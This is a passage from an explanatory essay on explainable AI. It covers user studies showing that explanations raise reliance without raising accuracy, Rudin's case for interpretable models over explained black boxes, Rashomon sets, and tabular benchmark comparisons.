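| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV, the test for named concepts, rejected the faulty classifier. Without the warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating from 4 to 3. The explanations may have raised some doubt, but a rating of 3 would not stop anyone from deploying the model.

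*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) shows why a heat map can miss a false cue. A classifier learned to recognise sheep by a patch that the researchers had added to the training pictures, so it mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM heat maps of those mistakes could not reveal the cause, because the pictures did not contain the patch. The most influential training examples did reveal it, since they showed sheep with the patch. Conversely, in tests without participants, Adebayo and colleagues found that heat maps often highlighted a hospital tag on an X-ray even when the model ignored it.

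*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some post-hoc explanations can detect unknown false cues, but its evidence comes from comparing explanations of sound and faulty models, not from people using the explanations. With interpretable models, people can search more directly by reading through a model's concepts or prototypes and marking the suspicious ones. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) had computer science students do this in six sessions, too few to estimate how often people would miss a false concept.

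### Deciding with the model's help

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Each participant judged 20 cases with help from GPT-4o. Some saw only its predictions, and others also read explanations that were neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

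The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy. Their type accounted for about 1% of the variation, after allowing for the difference between the two subjects. It did affect reliance, accounting for about 3% of the variation. People followed GPT-4o significantly more often with neutral explanations than with predictions alone, and much of the increase came from cases where GPT-4o was wrong.

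An explanation can make people rely on a model more without making them more accurate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model is right 70% of the time, and people follow 80% of its correct predictions and 60% of its wrong ones. With two possible answers, people are right in 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 68% of cases. If an explanation raises these rates to 83% and 67%, they are still right in 0.7 × 0.83 + 0.3 × 0.33 = 68% of cases.

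GPT-4o is much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with those of newer models and did not expect a different pattern, but they have not repeated the experiment. Their result agrees with an earlier study of more than 1,500 participants, described in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), in which explanations made people more likely to accept a model's decisions, including incorrect ones.

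Over-reliance does not always make decisions worse overall. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, written reasoning made people more likely to accept both good and bad AI suggestions. Novices trusted the suggestions more than experts did, which raised their overall accuracy even though they accepted more of the mistakes. If a model is usually better than its user, following it too often may do less harm than ignoring it too often.

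Giving people something they can check may help more than giving them an explanation. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, while sources helped them reject the wrong ones. It also cites evidence that people get better at spotting flawed claims when questions prompt them to reason about an answer.

### Faithful but unhelpful, unfaithful but convincing

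A faithful explanation describes the model, but a reviewer often needs facts about the world too. Suppose a customer with a new phone has just moved house. The explanation "either warning sign is enough for the maximum score" is correct, but the reviewer needs the removal company's invoice to establish that this payment is honest.

People may also misread a faithful explanation. BagNet always predicts the class whose heat map contains the most evidence. When Kim and colleagues showed people four of these maps and asked which class the model had predicted, they answered correctly only 50.4% of the time on bird pictures that BagNet had classified correctly and 30.0% on those it had misclassified. ProtoTree was hard to interpret because its similarity scores had a correlation of only 0.06 with people's own ratings, so a match that counted heavily in the calculation could look to people like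 no match at all. These problems may help explain why Colin and colleagues found that none of the faithfulness scores they tested predicted which heat maps would be useful.

An unfaithful explanation can be convincing because people supply the missing connection themselves. Rahimi and Jain (2022), in *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, showed 56 people ten reviews that a language model had classified as positive or negative. Half of the reviews had the five words with the highest gradient scores highlighted, and the other half had random words highlighted, excluding those five. Participants accepted the gradient-based highlights as support for the classification 80% of the time and the random ones 52%. The study is small, and some random words may have supported the classification by chance, but people who accept about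 half of random highlights are unlikely to catch subtler errors.

### From the laboratory to professional work

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public who worked online for a few minutes. The average session with Grad-CAM in HIVE lasted 6.9 minutes. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of how people misread feature scores, only 6 of the 316 participants reported extensive knowledge of credit applications. A loan officer, by contrast, can draw on years of past cases, can call the applicant, and may have to defend the decision later. Any of these differences could make an explanation more useful or unnecessary.

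Errors are also far more common in laboratory studies than in practice. Two thirds of the pictures Nguyen and colleagues used had wrong labels, because a study with few errors would need many more participants. A radiologist who sees one error in several hundred scans may check less carefully, and short experiments cannot show how attention changes over months of mostly correct predictions.

Some studies measure opinions instead of performance. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students whether heat maps gave them enough information and made them trust the classification. High ratings would not show that the students could find an error. In Kim and colleagues' HIVE study, participants said they would accept a model without explanations only if it was more accurate, by 6.2 points in low-risk uses and 10.9 in high-risk ones. The study measured this preference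 after most of the same explanations had failed to help people reject wrong predictions.

The tasks also leave out much of what developers do with explanations. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from the model's weights that it would overprice extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the apartment with three bathrooms. They had time to look for weaknesses before anyone used the model, whereas their participants saw the same weights while pricing one apartment after another.

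## The argument for replacing post-hoc explanation with interpretable models

Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. The argument has three premises. The first is that an explanation simpler than its model must be wrong somewhere. The second is that an interpretable model that predicts equally well usually exists. The third is that decisions about prison, medical treatment or credit need more than an approximate account of the model. If all three are true, a court or a bank gains nothing by keeping a black box and adding an explanation.

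### Why an explanation must be wrong somewhere

If an explanation matched everything the model computes, it would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere. Rudin adds that if an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong. People who don't know which ones are wrong have little reason to trust any of them.

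This argument works for surrogates, and Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a separate model that should replicate most of a black box's behaviour, but it doesn't work for statements that cover only part of the behaviour. For example, "correcting the address alone leaves the score of (1, 1) at 1" and "the score never falls when a warning sign gets stronger" are both exactly true and much simpler than the fraud network. Neither could replace the network, because neither gives a score for (0.3, 0.2).

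Rudin would call such statements "summaries of predictions" or "trends" and reserve the word "explanation" for something more complete. This is partly a dispute about words, but it also reflects a real worry that people read more into a partial account than it contains, like the customer who hears that the address "contributed 0.5" and expects that correcting it will lower the score.

Rudin's main example is the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, the secret tool for predicting reoffending. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores, and concluded that COMPAS depends on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. A surrogate can imitate a model's predictions using features that the model ignores,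 as the address-only surrogate did for the device-only fraud model. ProPublica could have reported how the scores differed between groups without claiming anything about which features COMPAS uses.

### The Rashomon set

Rudin's theoretical reason for the second premise is the *Rashomon set*, the set of all models of a given class that are about equally accurate on the same data. The name comes from a 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed it for the common situation in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set as every model f in the class that satisfies

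L(f) ≤ L(best model) + θ

where L is the average loss on the training data and θ is the extra loss that people are willing to tolerate. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the whole class that belongs to the set.

In the fraud example, two signs that are each present or absent have four combinations, and a rule can flag or pass each combination, so there are 16 possible rules. Suppose the company's records contain only frauds with both signs and honest payments with neither. Four rules then fit the records perfectly: flag a payment if either sign is present, flag it if both are, check only the device, or check only the address. The Rashomon ratio is 4/16, and two of the four rules need only one sign.

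Now suppose the records cover all four combinations equally, and the payments with at least one sign, and no others, were frauds. Only "flag if either sign is present" fits perfectly, so the ratio falls to 1/16. A one-sign rule would belong to the set only if the company tolerated errors on a quarter of its records.

A large set of accurate models is likely to include a simple one. Suppose a huge class of models includes 500 simple ones, scattered through it at random. If 1% of the class is accurate enough, the chance that none of the simple models is accurate enough is 0.99^500, which is less than 1%. If only 0.1% of the class is accurate enough, that chance rises to about 61%.

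Semenova and colleagues prove a result of this kind, but they concede that the random scattering is artificial, since nobody picks simple models at random. Another of their results instead assumes that the loss changes smoothly and that every complex model has a simple one close to it. Whether the second assumption holds depends on the problem. They also admit that nobody can measure the set of models that are accurate on new cases, which is the set that matters.

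Running several standard algorithms is much easier than searching for the best short list of rules, and it offers a clue about how that search will go. If boosted trees, a neural network and logistic regression all do about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large and the search is more likely to succeed.

A large set also means that its models can disagree about new cases, and the existing data cannot settle which is right. The four fraud rules agree about every past payment but disagree about a customer whose only warning sign is a new phone. If the company picks the device-only rule because it is easy to read, it has also decided to block that customer. Rudin sees having this choice as an advantage, because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them.

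### Rudin's cases: courts, credit and power cables

Rudin compares COMPAS and its more than 130 factors with a model from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short list of rules. From data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced a model that predicts arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

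It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its rates of correct and false alarms on the Florida data are similar to those of COMPAS.

The comparison shows that COMPAS, a secret model, was no better than a public one. It is weaker evidence about complex models because, as Rudin notes, experts designed COMPAS by hand from surveys, and it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it.

In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that asked entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. According to Rudin, interpretable models and explained black boxes performed equally well on the contest data.

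Rudin also argues that interpretability can raise accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team made larger gains by interpreting the results, correcting the data and dropping false assumptions about how the data had arisen. This is one project without a comparison group, and post-hoc tools can also expose bad data, as LIME did when it highlighted the word "Posting" in newsgroup headers. Still, Rudin's argument is a fair criticism of benchmarks, which normally keep the data fixed.

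### How well interpretable models do on tables

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability. In other words, an interpretable model need not be less accurate, though it may be on some datasets.

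*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that covers more kinds of interpretable model. It used 216 tabular datasets, testing nine methods on the 137 with numerical outcomes and seven on the 79 with yes-or-no outcomes. Four methods appear in both groups. The study included no black boxes, so its results can't show whether a neural network would have done better.

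The results show that the choice of interpretable method matters. For numerical outcomes, explainable boosting machines performed best. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was close behind, and ordinary linear models were near the bottom. Comparing a black box only with linear regression therefore exaggerates the accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable model. For yes-or-no outcomes, explainable boosting machines had a slight lead, but most of the other methods performed similarly, and the researchers could not predict from a dataset's properties which method would perform best.

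Interpretability also took computing time, with the more flexible methods needing 10 to 100 times as much as the simplest ones. GOSDT, the tree-building method that did well on the Monk 2 problem, took about 100 times as long as an ordinary greedy algorithm. Its trees were much smaller but, in this study, slightly less accurate.

The best source for comparing interpretable models with current black boxes is TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 tabular datasets. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) rates methods with the Elo system from chess. A basic random forest, which averages many decision trees, has 1,000 points, and a method that leads another by 400 points should beat it 91% of the time. The table shows the best version of each kind of model in the late-2026 standings from *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

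| Model | All 51 tables | 38 with categories as outcomes | 13 with numerical outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best tabular foundation model | 1,957 | 1,929 | 2,395 |
| XGBoost | 1,359 | 1,365 | 1,444 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| Linear model | 988 | 1,070 | 435 |

XGBoost is a popular black box that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Based on its lead over the explainable boosting machine, it should win about 65% of the time overall and 59% of the time when the outcomes are categories. A tabular foundation model is a neural network already trained on a great many real or artificial tables, so it can make predictions for a new table without further training. The best one should beat the explainable boosting machine about 98% of the time.

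Elo ratings count wins but ignore their margins. The benchmark also estimates how much switching to the best method for each table would reduce a method's error. The average reduction is 21% for the explainable boosting machine, 18% for XGBoost and 4% for Kumo-Tabular, the foundation model with the highest overall rating. The interpretable model is thus close to the black boxes of a few years ago but clearly behind the newest ones.

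This undermines Rudin and colleagues' 2021 claim that neural networks generally have no advantage on tabular data, although the claim was a reasonable reading of the evidence then. The second premise now needs qualifying, because on many tabular datasets the most accurate model is a black box that no known interpretable model matches.

The gap is wider for a single explainable boosting machine. The 1,254 points came from a blend of several versions, which is harder to read than one, and the best single configuration scored 1,220. The gap might be narrower on harder tests. TabArena tests models on cases much like those in the training data, while BeyondArena, a harder benchmark of 142 tables, includes tests on later periods and on new groups of cases. When the outcome is a category, Kumo-Tabular's expected win rate against XGBoost is 96% on TabArena but 85% on BeyondArena. BeyondArena did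 not include an explainable boosting machine, so it is unclear whether the gap to interpretable models narrows too.

The accuracy of interpretable models also depends on the type of tabular data. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many features, but remain competitive on small datasets. Newer designs may recover some of this accuracy. *XNNTab* (2025) describes an interpretable neural network for tabular data that matched its black-box competitors on two datasets and was slightly less accurate than XGBoost on four others.

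*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models and moving to complex ones only if the gain is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. How large a gain matters depends on the use. If a black box caught 95% of frauds and an additive model caught 94%, with the same number of false alarms, a company using the additive model would miss 100 more frauds in every 10,000. The company might accept that loss to have a model its reviewers can understand, but a hospital might not accept missing 100 more tumours in every 10,000.

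### Images and language

For images, Rudin and colleagues point to interpretable neural networks that match black boxes on demanding benchmarks, including prototype networks like the one that classified birds. But they apply a different standard of interpretability here, accepting prototype networks even though nobody can follow the earlier layers, whereas for tables they generally prefer a model whose full calculation people can follow.

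The second premise therefore holds for some image tasks, but only in a weaker sense of "interpretable". This weakens the case against post-hoc tools, because finding out what those earlier layers respond to still requires one. Sorting birds into species is also a much narrower task than answering any question about any photograph.

The evidence is even weaker for language models. Steerling-8B, the largest language model with a built-in concept layer, scored about 10% below open models of similar size, and weight-sparse transformers are hard to scale. No interpretable model comes close to the leading language models of late 2026. Many different networks may well write equally good text, but the Rashomon argument also requires a readable model close to one of them, and nobody has found one.

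Some critics of post-hoc explanation accept that simple models won't be enough. *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not Post-Hoc Explanations* starts from the disagreement between post-hoc methods. It calls for neural networks that are interpretable by design and rejects a return to traditional interpretable models. This is still a research programme, so a hospital that needs an image model today can't yet rely on it.

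### Why an approximation may not be enough

Rudin's third premise is that judges often have to combine a prediction with information the model doesn't use. The COMPAS score doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, so the judge has to consider that separately, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know it is left out. With a transparent model, they could see that the factor is missing.

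In the additive fraud model, for example, the new device added 3.0 to the log-odds that the 3 a.m. payment was fraudulent. If the customer proves by telephone that the device is theirs, a reviewer can subtract 3.0, which lowers the fraud probability from 0.82 to 0.18.

Complicated inputs also make mistakes more likely. If each of the 130 answers on a form has a 1% chance of being filled in wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. According to Rudin, such typing errors have affected real bail decisions. The CORELS model needs only age, sex and the number of prior offences, which a defendant's lawyer can check in a minute.

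One objection is that exact answers don't always require an interpretable model. The reviewer could remove the new-device sign, rerun the black box and read off the new score. This works for any feature the model includes. Even a transparent model has no weight for a feature it leaves out, such as the seriousness of a crime, so it can't show how adding that feature would change the score. People can at least see that the feature is missing, but publishing a list of a black box's inputs would reveal that too.

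Interpretable models don't guarantee better decisions either. In the apartment experiments, people who could see the model's weights were sometimes worse at correcting its errors. Rudin and colleagues accept that interpretable models don't automatically create trust and may create distrust. Their aim is more modest than improving decisions. They want people to have enough information to decide whether to trust a model.

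The most serious objection is that accuracy may matter more than interpretability. A patient with a tumour would presumably prefer the model more likely to detect it. Rudin's proposed rule avoids this conflict by barring black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The rule would still allow a more accurate black box. Rudin and colleagues also exempt low-stakes uses such as advertising, and tasks where people can check the result themselves, such as outlining the chambers of the heart on a scan.

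The rule would be hard to enforce, because a seller who fails to find an interpretable model may not have tried hard. Rudin points out that companies have little reason to try, since they can charge for a secret model but not for three rules that anyone can copy. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This is easier to defend, because it doesn't assume the second premise. Sellers would have to produce the evidence, and regulators could then judge case by case whether any extra accuracy is worth the loss of transparency.

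### What post-hoc tools can still do

Even someone who accepts all three premises has to deal with models that already exist. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that picked up on the word "portable", which indicated the type of X-ray machine. Rudin writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model" (a black box with a post-hoc explanation), would have exposed this. Rudin also accepts black boxes as a way to find out how accurate a model could be, which helps people see how much accuracy they lose by using an interpretable one.

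The argument for interpretable models is harder to apply to general-purpose models, because the constraints that make a model interpretable depend on its domain. A language model that drafts contracts and repairs software has no single domain. Developers can train such a model to be easier to explain without restricting its form, but the explanation will still come from a separate procedure.

Outside auditors, such as regulators and journalists, have even less choice because they usually can't retrain a company's model and may see only its inputs and outputs. ProPublica was in that position with COMPAS. Better laws could force companies to disclose more, but until then auditors can only query the model or study its past decisions. They should prefer direct tests to attribution scores where they can, since a dishonest company can build a model for which LIME gives misleading explanations.

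Post-hoc explanations are also useful as hypotheses, because a wrong one can do no harm if somebody tests it before acting on it. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, give the example of a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues of networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the markers that indicate the left and right sides of the body. To test whether the markers mattered, the researchers swapped them between positive and negative images. This changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

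The positive and negative training images had come from different sources, so the markers happened to predict the diagnosis. The saliency maps suggested that the model relied on the markers, and the swap and the results from the new hospitals confirmed it.

### From the model to the world

Researchers in fields from neuroscience to economics often hope to learn about brains or markets by training a network on data and explaining it with a tool such as SHAP. Oh and Jin warn that such an explanation doesn't establish how brains or markets work, even if it is perfectly faithful and the network predicts perfectly. Accurate predictions show that the model's outputs match what happens, and a faithful explanation shows how the model produces those outputs, but the world may produce the same outcomes in a different way.

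In the X-ray study, the maps correctly showed that the networks used the markers. But the maps did not distinguish the markers, an accident of data collection, from cloudy areas in the lungs, a sign of disease. The researchers could tell the difference because they knew how radiologists read X-rays and where the images had come from.

Testing at new hospitals won't always expose such a fault. Suppose sick patients tend to lie in a different position from healthy ones at every hospital anyone can test. A network that uses the patient's position will then make the same predictions as one that uses signs of the disease, and further testing on ordinary patients can't distinguish them. Researchers would need cases where position doesn't vary with disease, such as a ward that photographs every patient in the same position, but they would only know to look for such a ward if they already suspected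 that position matters.

In Oh and Jin's last case, two models can be right about every possible input and still work in different ways, so at most one of them works the way the world does. This can happen without any misleading feature. Even if all the fraud network's scores were correct, the subtraction it uses to compute them would not show how fraud happens.

A scientist can still treat the explanation as a hypothesis about how the world works. Oh and Jin think that even this requires outside support from established theory, similar systems that people already understand, or an experiment. Without that support, the scientist can't tell a promising clue from an accident of the training data.

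A faithful explanation of an interpretable model may still not describe the world. It might if the model's designers build a causal theory into its structure, but Oh and Jin argue that the causal knowledge then comes from the designers rather than the data.
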